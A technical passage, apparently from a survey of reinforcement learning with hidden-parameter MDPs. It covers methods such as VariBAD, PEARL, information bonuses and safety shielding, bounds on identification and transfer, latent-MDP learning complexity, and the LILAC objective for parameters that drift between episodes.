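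The probe policy earns reward when the encoder, together with a decoder that reconstructs the record, assigns a high likelihood to what happened. This can reward standing still. On the cart, standing still produces movements with variance 0.04, while a full push produces a variance of 0.29 because it adds the variation in $\theta$. With an ideal model, the average log-likelihood of a step is 0.19 for standing still and −0.80 for pushing, so the policy earns more from the action that reveals nothing about $\theta$. The cart is therefore a counterexample to Yang and colleagues' argument that the policy cannot exploit the reward by standing still because noise would make the records differ anyway. In their tests, however, this reward worked better than rewards for large or varied movements.

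*Ada-Diffuser* is a more recent latent-conditioned design that builds on diffusion models. These networks learn to remove noise from corrupted examples, which lets them turn pure noise into a new example. A diffusion planner generates a whole sequence of states and actions this way, removing the noise step by step while a signal such as a desired return steers the result. *Ada-Diffuser* adds an inferred hidden variable to the input.

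*Ada-Diffuser* relies on a theorem that, under certain conditions, four consecutive observations are enough to recover the distribution of the hidden variable: two past ones, the present one and the next. An agent that is about to act hasn't seen the next observation, so *Ada-Diffuser* alternates between generating the next state and action and refining its estimate of the hidden variable. It improved on earlier methods across 8 environments and 23 settings. Because its model learns from recorded trajectories, it can only reproduce probing that already appears in them, and it has no direct way to work out whether a probe would gain more reward than it gives up.

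### Learning a policy on the belief

*VariBAD* trains a policy that receives a summary of the agent's uncertainty. The method belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. It has three neural networks:

- The encoder reads the history $\tau_{:t}$ of states, actions and rewards up to step $t$, and outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution $q(w \mid \tau_{:t})$ over the embedding $w$. It is a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each step.
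- The decoder receives a value of $w$ and predicts next states and rewards. It is a model of the dynamics and reward that all tasks share.
- The policy $\pi(a \mid s, q)$ receives the current state along with the mean and variance from the encoder.

Training the encoder and decoder requires a measure of how well they explain the data. The natural choice is the likelihood of a whole trajectory, $p(\tau) = \int p(\tau \mid w)\, p(w)\, dw$, but the integral over all embeddings is intractable. We can rewrite it as an average over any distribution $q$ and then use the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

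$$\log p(\tau) = \log \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(\tau \mid w)\,p(w)}{q(w)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\big[\log p(\tau \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The right-hand side is the variational lower bound. Perez and colleagues maximised an expression of the same form, but their agent needed 100 rounds of gradient updates each time it revised its belief. In *VariBAD*, the encoder learns to output a good $q$ in a single forward pass, so the agent can update its belief at every step.

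The expected log-likelihood is again a sum over transitions and rewards. In *VariBAD* the sum runs to the end of the trajectory, which is recorded in full during training, although the encoder has seen only the first $t$ steps. Since the decoder must also predict later steps, the encoder has to infer something about states the agent has not yet visited.

When the bound includes the future, the distribution that maximises it is no longer the Bayesian belief. Suppose the cart has an episode of four full pushes, with the decoder fixed at the true dynamics and $p(w)$ at the true prior. Before the first push, the correct belief is the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.5. But the $q$ that maximises the bound, averaged over possible futures, has precision $4 + 4 \times 25 = 104$ and a standard deviation of only 0.10, as if the agent had already seen all four moves.

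In practice the decoder is not fixed, and the policy learns to use whatever the encoder outputs, so a distribution that is too narrow need not harm the agent's behaviour. But the encoder's variance may then differ from the agent's true uncertainty.

Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise total reward over the adaptation period, which reinforces early probes that lead to higher rewards later. They usually do not let the policy's training signal change the encoder, which makes learning faster and stops the two objectives from interfering. In a new task the agent needs only the encoder and policy, whose weights stay fixed.

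### What *VariBAD* learned

The first test was a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, loses 0.1 on every step it isn't at the goal and gains 1 on every step it is. After 15 steps it returns to the start. The best policy searches the possible squares without retracing its steps, then goes straight to the goal in later episodes. That policy matches an oracle that knows the goal from the second episode on. *VariBAD* matched the oracle from the third, averaged over 20 seeds. Its predicted chance of a reward fell to zero on squares it had visited, and its variance dropped close to zero once it found the goal.

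The other tests used simulated robots that had to run in one of two directions, run at an unknown speed, or walk with randomised physical properties. *VariBAD* adapted within the first episode and came close to an oracle's performance. These tasks need little exploration. For example, when the reward depends on speed in the correct direction, a few steps are enough to tell which of the two it is. The grid test is therefore better evidence that the agent learned to search.

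The robot tests also included RL², which is *VariBAD* without the decoder and the variational bound. RL² is a recurrent policy that learns what to remember from reward alone. It also adapted within one episode, but its learning was slower and less stable, and it did worse on one of the tasks with two directions. An explicit belief seems to make training easier, but a network can learn to adapt without one.

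In the journal version, Zintgraf and colleagues added the ML1 tasks of Meta-World, in which a simulated robot arm has to find out where its goal is. *VariBAD* was the first method to fully solve two of the three tasks.

The belief and the policy are reliable only for tasks like those in training. Zintgraf and colleagues expect both to fail on other tasks, because the encoder will produce the wrong belief and the policy will receive inputs it has not learned to handle.

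### Acting on a sampled task

PEARL, the method Perez and colleagues used as a comparison for their ant, also learns a distribution over an embedding, but its policy receives one sampled value instead of the whole distribution. The agent draws a value from its current distribution, acts on it for a whole episode, adds the new data to its history and draws again (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019, *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*). This is a learned form of posterior sampling, an older strategy in which the agent acts optimally for one sampled MDP at a time. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls PEARL a landmark method and a frequent benchmark.

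On the cart with $c = 1.3$, an agent that uses posterior sampling draws a $\theta$ from the prior. It pushes only if the draw is above 1.3, which happens 27 percent of the time. Otherwise it stands still for the whole episode and learns nothing. Unlike a plug-in planner, it does eventually push, after 3.6 episodes on average. But its choice does not depend on the number of remaining steps, so it is as likely to push on the last step, when a probe can only lose reward, as it is when a probe would clearly be worthwhile.

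The agent holds the sample fixed for an episode because, if it drew a new goal at every step, it might wander around the middle and never reach any of them. But this means it can't use what it learns until the next episode. In the robot tasks with two directions, a draw from the prior is wrong about half the time, and the agent then runs the wrong way until the episode ends. In Zintgraf and colleagues' tests, PEARL performed well only from the third episode on. On the grid, exact posterior sampling needed six episodes.

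The order of transitions does not matter when $\theta$ is constant, so PEARL's encoder turns each transition into a normal distribution over the embedding and multiplies these distributions together. Their precisions add, as they do for the cart. Rakelly and colleagues tried training the encoder to reconstruct states and rewards, as *VariBAD* does, but got better results by training it to improve the critic, a network that estimates the value of actions.

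PEARL's main advantage is that it needs much less training data. Its policy learns from a store of all past experience, while its encoder learns only from recent data, because the encoder's inputs must resemble what the agent will see in a new task. Letting the encoder sample from the whole store made performance significantly worse. On six families of robot tasks, averaged over three seeds, PEARL needed 20 to 100 times fewer training steps than earlier methods, and its final performance was 50 to 100 percent higher in five of the six. Rakelly and colleagues measured performance after the agent had already collected two episodes in the new task, so these results do not conflict with PEARL's poor first episode.

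Another experiment tested whether PEARL benefits from representing its uncertainty. A point robot had to find a goal on a semicircle, and during testing it received a reward only near the goal. During training it received a reward at every step, because learning from the sparse reward alone would have been extremely difficult. PEARL began to adapt after about five episodes, while a version with a single estimate instead of a distribution failed to solve the task. The plug-in planner on the cart fails for a similar reason, since an agent with one fixed guess has no systematic way to try another.

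### Rewarding the agent for information

A more direct remedy is to add a bonus to the reward for actions that reveal $\theta$. How much an action reveals is usually measured by Fisher information, which is large when a small change in $\theta$ would noticeably change the likelihood of what the agent sees. For a push of strength $a$, the Fisher information is $25a^2$, which is also the amount the push adds to the precision.

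With several unknown parameters, the agent may gather a lot of information that it can't use. Suppose the track may tilt slightly, which adds an unknown drift $\kappa$ to every move:

$$s' - s = \theta a + \kappa + \varepsilon$$

After $n$ pushes the Fisher information is a matrix,

$$F = 25\begin{pmatrix} \sum_t a_t^2 & \sum_t a_t \\ \sum_t a_t & n \end{pmatrix}$$

A common objective is the sum of its diagonal entries. Four full pushes forward score 200, and so do two forward and two backward. But the four forward pushes reveal only the sum $\theta + \kappa$, so the agent cannot tell a light cart from a tilted track. Subtracting the part of the information about $\theta$ that a change in $\kappa$ could explain equally well leaves

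$$25\Big(\sum_t a_t^2 - \frac{(\sum_t a_t)^2}{n}\Big)$$

This is 0 for four pushes forward, 25 for two pushes forward and two steps of standing still, and 100 for two pushes in each direction. Standing still is informative now because it measures the drift.

*Learning What Matters* applies this correction to robots with between 31 and 119 physical parameters. It first uses the Fisher matrix to select parameters that can be identified from the data and are not near-duplicates of one another. It then rewards information about those parameters, after subtracting whatever the remaining parameters could explain.

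In simulation, over 25 seeds, the method reduced the error in predicted motion by 35 percent compared with rewarding information about all parameters, and by 22 percent compared with ignoring the parameters that were not selected. All three methods had about the same error in their parameter estimates. The gain came from estimating the parameters that affect the motion most. On a humanoid robot, the method selected 16 of 119 parameters, which accounted for 53 percent of the prediction error.

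A drawback of the bonus is that the agent receives it whether or not the information is useful for the task. On the cart with $c = 1.3$, the last push loses 0.3 points and brings 25 units of information. With any weight on the bonus above 0.012, the agent would push even though it has no steps left to use what it learns. In *Learning What Matters*, rewarding information about all parameters led to weaker policies. A belief planner doesn't need a bonus, since it already counts information by exactly how much it raises later rewards, but no one can compute its plan for a robot with 119 unknown parameters.

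### Staying safe before the parameter is known

Probing can also be dangerous. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) adds a cost function to the HiP-MDP. The cost is 1 when the agent does something unsafe, such as hitting an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. The agent has to maximise its reward while keeping the average cost per step below a limit.

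Their dynamics model is a weighted sum of shared functions, like the one Doshi-Velez and Konidaris proposed in 2013, but with neural networks as the functions. The agent finds the weights for a new instance by least squares and gives them to a latent-conditioned policy. A second component, the shield, checks the policy's actions whenever the agent is close to danger:

1. The policy proposes several actions.
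2. The dynamics model predicts the next state for each one.
3. The shield calculates how far each predicted state is from danger and subtracts a safety margin.
4. The agent picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that are still safe. If there are none, it takes the one with the best score.

Conformal prediction sets the margin from the model's past errors. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 2 percent, the margin is based on the 98th smallest error. Kwon and colleagues use a version that keeps adjusting the margin as new errors arrive.

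The average cost per step is provably at most $\delta + \bar\epsilon(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the permitted failure rate of the predictions and $\bar\epsilon$ is an unknown number between 0 and 1. If a safe action is always available, $\bar\epsilon$ is 0 and the bound is $\delta$. Otherwise, the bound can be as high as 1, which guarantees nothing.

In simulation, two types of robot had to reach goals, press buttons, push objects and drive in circles. Gravity, mass, friction, damping and inertia varied between episodes, and the test values lay outside the training range. Kwon and colleagues had also trained the shielded agent to avoid unsafe actions. It balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods. Those six received the true parameters but had no comparable shield, so the result does not show that estimating $\theta$ is better than knowing it. The shield was active on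 7 to 29 percent of steps and made episodes take 5 to 45 percent longer. The comparison used only three random seeds per method.

Under a safety margin, information has a second kind of value because it can make a forbidden action acceptable. Suppose the cart stands 1.5 metres from the end of the track, and a push is acceptable only if there is at least a 95 percent chance that the cart stays on. Under the prior, a full push moves the cart less than 1.89 metres with 95 percent probability, so it is too risky. If the agent first pushes the cart the other way, brings it back, and still estimates $\theta$ at 1, the 95 percent bound falls below 1.45 metres and the full push becomes acceptable. Kwon and colleagues' shield would widen or narrow its margin as its predictions got worse or better, but the method does not reward the agent for making the exploratory push.

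## What can be proved about identifying and using the parameter

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris expected an agent to identify a new task instance rapidly by updating its belief about $\theta$. The speed depends on how much the predictions differ between possible values of $\theta$, and we can calculate it in simple cases.

### How many observations it takes

Suppose $\theta$ has two possible values, equally likely at the start. At each step a wheel may slip, with probability 0.6 under the first value and 0.4 under the second. A slip multiplies the odds in favour of the first value by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and a step without a slip divides them by 1.5. The logarithm of the odds therefore rises or falls by $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$. If the first value is the true one, the average change per observation is

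$$0.6 \times 0.405 - 0.4 \times 0.405 \approx 0.081$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. To reach odds of 99 to 1, which have a logarithm of 4.60, the agent needs about 57 observations. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, each observation gives 1.76 nats and about three are enough.

These figures describe the average case. After exactly 57 observations, the wrong value still looks more likely about 6 percent of the time, and it takes about 130 observations to reduce that to 1 percent.

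If the two probabilities are $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}$ and $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{\delta}{2}$, each observation gives about $2\delta^2$ nats when $\delta$ is small. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of observations needed. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the agent needs about 5,700 observations.

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, prove a general version for $M$ possible tasks. They assume that the next-state probabilities of any two tasks differ by at least $\delta$ for every state and action. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is half the summed difference in probabilities and equals 0.2 for the slipping wheel. If the agent picks the most likely task after $n$ transitions, its chance of being wrong is at most

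$$M\, e^{-\delta^2 n/2}$$

For two tasks and $\delta = 0.2$, this guarantees an error below 1 percent after 265 transitions, twice as many as the wheel needs. Going from 2 to 200 tasks adds only 230 transitions. However, the assumption requires every action to be informative. A cart that the agent does not push moves in the same way for every $\theta$, so $\delta$ is 0 there and the bound never falls.

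### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose a plug-in planner uses the estimate $\hat\theta$. Let the rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and not depend on $\theta$, and let the dynamics change smoothly:

$$\sum_{s'} \big|T(s' \mid s,a,\theta) - T(s' \mid s,a,\hat\theta)\big| \;\le\; L\,|\theta - \hat\theta|$$

We first compare the values $V_\theta^\pi$ and $V_{\hat\theta}^\pi$ of one fixed policy $\pi$ under the two parameters. Their difference has two parts. The next state may have a different value under the two parameters, which contributes at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference $D$. The next state may also be a different one. Values lie between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so they are never further than half that range from its midpoint, and shifting probability between states changes the average by at most $L|\theta-\hat\theta|$ times half the range. Together,

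$$D \;\le\; \gamma D + \gamma L|\theta-\hat\theta|\,\frac{R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L|\theta-\hat\theta|\,R_{\max}}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Now let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the true $\theta$ and $\hat\pi$ the best policy for $\hat\theta$. The loss splits into three differences:

$$V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi} = \big(V_\theta^{\pi^*} - V_{\hat\theta}^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(V_{\hat\theta}^{\pi^*} - V_{\hat\theta}^{\hat\pi}\big) + \big(V_{\hat\theta}^{\hat\pi} - V_\theta^{\hat\pi}\big)$$

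The middle one is at most 0, because $\hat\pi$ is optimal for $\hat\theta$. The other two are at most $D$ each, so

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{\gamma L|\theta-\hat\theta|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The transfer bound of Zhang and colleagues also has $(1-\gamma)^2$ in the denominator once it is corrected.

The bound can be loose. For example, a robot earns 1 point per step until it falls, and $\gamma = 0.99$. On the careful route it falls with probability 0.25 percent per step on any floor. On the fast route the probability is 0.5 percent if the floor is slippery and 0 if it is dry. A robot that wrongly believes the floor is dry takes the fast route and earns 66.9 points on average, 13.3 fewer than the 80.2 it would have earned on the careful route. The summed difference in probabilities is 0.01, so the bound allows a loss of up to 99, nearly the maximum return of 100.

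The robot also has little chance of correcting its belief in time. Starting from even odds, it has to take the fast route for 917 steps without falling before the odds are 99 to 1 that the floor is dry, but $\gamma = 0.99$ corresponds to a task of about a hundred steps. A fall would show at once that the floor is slippery, but too late to help. With even odds, the best policy is to take the fast route, which earns 83.4 points on average. An oracle earns 90.1, and no method of inference or planning can close that gap.

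Short episodes with similar tasks are hard for this reason, but not when the episodes are very short. Let $\Delta$ be the summed difference in probabilities. As a fraction of the largest possible return, the loss from a mistake about $\theta$ is at most about $\Delta$ times the length of the task. With probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, $\Delta$ is 0.04, so a mistake has little effect in tasks far shorter than 25 steps. In tasks much longer than 5,700 steps, the agent has time to identify $\theta$. Between these lengths, neither argument rules out a large loss.

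### Bounds that use smoothness

The simple bound treats any two different next states as completely different, however close they are. For the two noise-free carts that move 1.00 and 1.01 metres, with rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, it only limits the loss to 180, although the largest possible return is 10.

Fu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Model and Policy Transfer in Hidden-Parameter MDPs*, measure the difference by how far the next state moves instead. Let $k_\theta$ and $k_s$ be the most that the next state can shift per unit change in $\theta$ and in the current state, and let $r_\theta$ and $r_s$ be the corresponding limits for the reward. If the agent plans with a model that is exact apart from the error in $\theta$, and $\gamma k_s < 1$, their bound is

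$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{|\theta-\hat\theta|}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_\theta + \frac{\gamma\, r_s k_\theta}{1-\gamma k_s}\Big)$$

The printed bound is too small by a factor of 2. Suppose that the reward is $\theta a$, for actions between −1 and 1, and that the action doesn't affect the state. An agent whose estimate is just above 0 chooses $a = 1$. If the true $\theta$ is −0.1, it gets −0.1 at each step, when $a = -1$ would have given it 0.1. It therefore loses 0.2 per step, but the printed bound is only about 0.1. The derivation above gives the missing factor because the error counts once for each of the two policies.

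With the factor restored, the bound for the two carts is 1.8 out of a possible 10, if the reward changes by at most 1 point per metre. This is a large improvement on 180. But the condition $\gamma k_s < 1$ excludes systems in which small differences in state grow quickly. Fu and colleagues show that the error in a prediction $n$ steps ahead is at most

$$k_\theta|\theta-\hat\theta|\,\big(1 + k_s + k_s^2 + \dots + k_s^{\,n-1}\big)$$

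If the error after one step is 0.01, the error after 50 steps is at most 0.10 for $k_s = 0.9$, 0.50 for $k_s = 1$ and 11.6 for $k_s = 1.1$. The acrobot that failed when its mass changed from 1.00 to 1.01 probably has $k_s > 1$.

They also give a bound for policy transfer, their name for acting with a latent-conditioned policy:

$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \frac{p_\theta\,|\theta-\hat\theta|}{1-\gamma}\Big(r_a + \frac{\gamma\, r_s k_a}{1-\gamma k_s}\Big)$$

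Here $p_\theta$ is how fast the policy's action changes with $\theta$, and $r_a$ and $k_a$ limit how much the action can affect the reward and the next state, respectively. The printed version has an extra factor $\gamma$, which would leave out the reward lost through a wrong first action. Fu and colleagues conclude that policy transfer should be more robust when different actions have similar effects, and model transfer when neighbouring states have similar dynamics.

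That conclusion does not follow from the bounds, which assume that the learned model and the learned policy are both optimal. If both agents receive the same single estimate $\hat\theta$, they both follow the best policy for $\hat\theta$, so they lose the same amount and the smaller bound applies to both. For the cart with a cost of pushing, the best action jumps from no push to a full push when $\theta$ passes $c$. No finite $p_\theta$ exists, so the second bound gives no limit on the loss, although an agent that acts on a slightly wrong estimate loses very little.

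In practice the two methods differ because neither the model nor the policy is perfect. Fu and colleagues compared them in two simulated problems, where a ball had to reach a goal in an unknown direction or cross an unknown wind. Each agent explored for one episode and then kept its estimate fixed. As the step size or the distance to the goal changed, the average return mostly moved in the direction that the bounds predicted. This only weakly supports the bounds, since changing the distance to the goal can also change the return of an agent that knows $\theta$. Fu and colleagues also note that policy transfer often does better simply because model-free algorithms are better on ordinary MDPs.

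### Learning the tasks without labels

The bounds so far assume that the agent already knows how $\theta$ affects the dynamics. Learning how it does can be much harder. A latent MDP is a hidden-parameter MDP with a finite number $M$ of tasks. Each episode lasts $H$ steps and starts with a newly drawn random task, and the agent never learns which task it had.

Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021), in *RL for Latent MDPs*, prove that some latent MDPs with $S$ states and $A$ actions require on the order of $(SA/M)^M/\epsilon^2$ episodes before the agent can come within $\epsilon$ of the best policy. (Their abstract gives the simpler form $(SA)^M$.) Their example is a kind of combination lock. With three tasks and ten actions, it works like this:

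- One sequence of three actions is correct. In task 1, a wrong action puts the agent in a dead end, and the complete sequence pays 1.
- Task 2 never pays. It lets the agent past the first step whatever it does, and past the second step only if its action there is wrong.
- Task 3 never pays either. It lets the agent past the first step only if its action is wrong, and past the second only if its action is correct.

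Whatever the agent does, it gets past the first step in two thirds of episodes and past the second in one third. It therefore can't learn anything about the correct sequence from how far it gets, and has to try the 1,000 sequences until one earns a reward. Even the correct sequence earns a reward in only a third of episodes, so a random guess succeeds about once in 3,000 episodes. With ten tasks and ten steps, there are ten billion sequences.

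The lock is easy to open if the task stays the same. An agent that faced task 1 in every episode would find the three actions in order, with at most ten tries for each, so it would need at most 30 episodes. The setting of Doshi-Velez and Konidaris is close to this, because their data are grouped by instance. The lower bound applies when the task changes after every episode and nobody records which task it was.

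Kwon and colleagues show that even if the agent learns the task's identity only at the end of each episode, its total loss over $K$ episodes grows only as $HS\sqrt{MAHK}$, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. In simulations with 7 tasks, 15 states and 3 actions, an agent told the task's identity in this way reached the optimal policy. An agent that was never told did equally well if it started from a good model, but got stuck with a worse policy if it started from a random one.

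Tasks that are different enough can replace the labels, because the agent can then work out from the episode itself which task it had. Several versions of this condition remove the exponential lower bound:

- According to Kwon and colleagues, the multi-task method of Brunskill and Li (2013) needs the tasks to differ clearly only at some states and actions. But the episodes must be long enough to visit every state and action many times, on the order of $S^2A/\delta^2$ steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and $\delta = 0.2$, that is about a million steps.
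- Kwon and colleagues require a difference of at least $\delta$ at every state and action. The necessary length then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, but their method needs a good initial model, or further assumptions that allow it to find one.
- Chen and colleagues remove the need for an initial model. Their algorithm learns from a polynomial number of episodes if each one has on the order of $\log(MS/\epsilon\delta)/\delta^2$ steps, which is a few hundred to a few thousand in the same example.

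Chen and colleagues also prove that the last condition is nearly the best possible. No algorithm can learn from a polynomial number of episodes much shorter than $\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2$ steps. To show this, they take a hard latent MDP and attach a weak random signal to it. Each task becomes many tasks whose signals have slightly different distributions, all at least $\delta$ apart, so the family meets the condition. But in a short episode, the mixture of signals from one original task looks almost the same as the mixture from another, so the agent learns almost nothing from the signal.

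Learning is still possible when the tasks are not clearly different, provided there are few of them. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024), in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable*, give the first algorithm with a guarantee that does not assume clearly different tasks. It keeps a set of models that fit the data and looks for a policy for which two of them predict different outcomes. It then collects data by combining segments of the policies found so far, with some random actions between segments, and discards the models that no longer fit. The proof uses the fact that with $M$ tasks, the agent only has to get the joint behaviour right at up to $2M-1$ time steps, not over the whole episode.

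The number of episodes is of the order

$$\big(M^4 S^6 A^4 H^7\big)^{2M-1}\,\frac{M^4H^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

times logarithmic factors and a term for the size of the model class. The length $H$ is not in the exponent, which settles a question that the 2021 paper had left open. But for 2 tasks, 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the formula exceeds $10^{46}$ episodes. It shows how the difficulty scales and is no guide to how much data a practical algorithm would need.

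### Planning when the tasks are known

Computing a policy is PSPACE-complete in the worst case even for an agent that knows every task and the prior, as the assistance problem built from a logical formula showed. Fern and Tadepalli point out that a POMDP with deterministic dynamics is only NP-complete. Their assistance problems stay hard in a deterministic environment because the user acts at random.

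They also found a simple, good policy for a restricted kind of assistance. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers help with one particular action. The user accepts if that action suits the goal, which earns 1 point, and otherwise carries on without penalty. The assistant keeps a list of the goals that fit everything the user has done, and offers the action that suits the largest share of them, weighted by the prior. Each rejection rules out goals that hold at least half of the remaining probability. With 1,024 equally likely goals, the assistant therefore makes at most 10 wrong offers, however long the episode.

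In general, the average number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the prior in bits. If one goal has probability 0.9 and ten others have 0.01 each, the bound is 0.8. Computing the optimal policy is still PSPACE-complete for this restricted problem, so we can infer little from the hardness result about how well a simple policy can do.

Some recent papers drop the prior and look for the policy with the best return in its worst task. Such a policy may have to be random. If one task rewards going left and the other rewards going right, and the agent has a single move and no clue which task it is in, either fixed choice earns 0 in one of the tasks, while a coin flip earns half the reward on average in both. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, note that this problem is also PSPACE-complete for a finite set of MDPs.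 They prove that if policies can use only the current state and the time step, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The complexity class of that problem lies between NP and PSPACE, so planning remains hard even without memory.

Clear differences between tasks help planning too, but less than they help learning. Chen and colleagues' planner considers every possible history of the first $n$ steps, then commits to the most likely task and follows the best policy for it. Its running time grows as $(SA)^{2\log(M/\epsilon)/\delta^2}$. For 2 tasks, 10 states, 2 actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about $10^{12}$ when $\delta = 0.8$ and about $10^{195}$ when $\delta = 0.2$. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, under a standard conjecture about how hard logical puzzles are to solve.

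With only two tasks, though, a planner wouldn't work this way, because the belief is a single number between 0 and 1 and a grid of a thousand points can cover it. Kwon and colleagues' 2021 paper gives the running time of such a method as proportional to $HSA$ times a factor that grows exponentially with the number of tasks, $M$, regardless of how similar the tasks are. Planning for two or three hidden tasks is therefore usually feasible, even when the agent cannot tell them apart within an episode.

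## When the parameter changes between episodes

The original hidden-parameter model assumes that $\theta$ is drawn independently for each instance and that the boundaries between instances are known. Real tasks often have clear boundaries, but the draws are not independent, because weather, payloads and people's preferences tend to carry over from one day to the next. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris left slow shifts and rare jumps to future work in 2016, and Xie and colleagues proposed a model for changes between episodes in 2020.

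### A chain of tasks

Their dynamic-parameter MDP (DP-MDP) is a family of MDPs indexed by $\theta$, as before. $\theta$ fixes the dynamics and the reward and stays constant during an episode. Only the origin of the next value is new:

$$\theta_1 \sim P_\Theta, \qquad \theta_{i+1} \sim p(\theta' \mid \theta_i)$$

where $i$ counts episodes. If $p(\theta' \mid \theta)$ equals $P_\Theta(\theta')$ for every $\theta$, the draws are independent and we are back at the HiP-MDP. If $\theta$ always copies itself, the agent faces a single MDP for ever. The rule does not involve the agent's actions, so $\theta$ is exogenous: the agent can follow it but not influence it.

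Within an episode the agent updates its belief about $\theta$ as in the original model. At the boundary it passes the belief through the transition rule:

$$b_{i+1}(\theta') = \int p(\theta' \mid \theta)\, b_i(\theta)\, d\theta$$

Here $b_i$ is the belief at the end of episode $i$, and $b_{i+1}$ is the belief at the start of episode $i+1$. This is the prediction step of the ordinary POMDP update, applied once per episode instead of at every time step.

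The pushed cart shows how much this can matter. Suppose the agent gets a new cart in every episode and successive carts resemble each other:

$$\theta_{i+1} = 1 + \rho\,(\theta_i - 1) + \eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim N\big(0,\; 0.25\,(1-\rho^2)\big)$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, sets how closely each cart's hidden parameter resembles the previous cart's. The noise is scaled so that the parameter still follows $N(1, 0.25)$ in the long run, whatever $\rho$ is. Between episodes, a normal belief with mean $m$ and variance $v$ stays normal, with mean $1 + \rho(m-1)$ and variance $\rho^2 v + 0.25(1-\rho^2)$.

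Suppose the agent has pushed one cart ten times and estimates that cart's $\theta$ at 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The table gives the agent's belief about the next cart before touching it, and the chance that this cart is worth pushing at a penalty of 1.3 per unit of strength.

| Resemblance $\rho$ | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that $\theta > 1.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent carts) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 27% |
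| 0.5 | 1.40 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 1.72 | 0.23 | 97% |
| 1 (the same cart) | 1.80 | 0.06 | over 99.9% |

At $\rho = 0.9$ the agent can push at full strength from the first step. If its last estimate had been 0.5 instead, the chance would be 0.04 percent and it should not push the next cart. But if it then stopped pushing, its estimate would become outdated. After ten episodes without a push, the mean would be back up to 0.83 and the standard deviation to 0.47, so a probe may soon be worthwhile again.

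Information also becomes more valuable, because it remains useful after the episode ends. If each episode has only four steps and the carts are independent, using a full push as a probe loses 0.3 points and gains back only 0.22. With $\rho = 0.9$, the same probe also gains about 0.058 points on each of the four steps of the next episode, which brings the total gain to 0.45, more than the 0.3 lost.

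### The LILAC objective

The agent knows neither the rule $p(\theta' \mid \theta)$ nor how $\theta$ affects the dynamics and the reward. Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, learns both while it acts, using an embedding $w_i$ in place of $\theta_i$.

They derive its objective by treating control as a problem of inference. Suppose that each step of an episode carries a marker $O_t$, which is 1 if the action was "optimal". Let the probability of this be $\exp(r_t)$, with the rewards shifted so that none is above 0. A sequence of steps with a total reward of −1 is then optimal throughout with probability 0.37, and one with a total of −3 with probability 0.05. Let $O$ without a subscript stand for the event that every step is optimal. The inequality behind the variational lower bound gives, up to a constant,

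$$\log p(O = 1) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, which is the quantity that soft actor-critic maximises.

At the start of episode $i$, the agent has the trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_{i-1}$ and wants the coming episode to be optimal. The joint log-probability of the two splits into a sum:

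$$\log p(\tau_{1:i-1},\, O_i = 1) = \log p(\tau_{1:i-1}) + \log p(O_i = 1 \mid \tau_{1:i-1})$$

To bound the probability of the past, Xie and colleagues use an encoder $q(w_j \mid \tau_j)$, which turns one episode into a distribution over its embedding. The result is the representation objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} = \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_t \log p(s_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t, w_j)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w_j \mid \tau_j)\,\|\,p(w_j \mid w_{j-1})\big) \Big)$$

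The two terms have the same roles as in *VariBAD*, but the prior is different. *VariBAD* uses a standard normal prior for each new task, so the order of tasks doesn't affect it. LILAC uses the learned transition rule as the prior, so the divergence both trains the forecast and favours embeddings that form a predictable sequence.

For the coming episode, they average over the forecast and apply the inequality again:

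$$\log p(O_i = 1 \mid \tau_{1:i-1}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w_i \mid \tau_{1:i-1})}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t; w) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, w)\Big] = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$$

LILAC maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}$.

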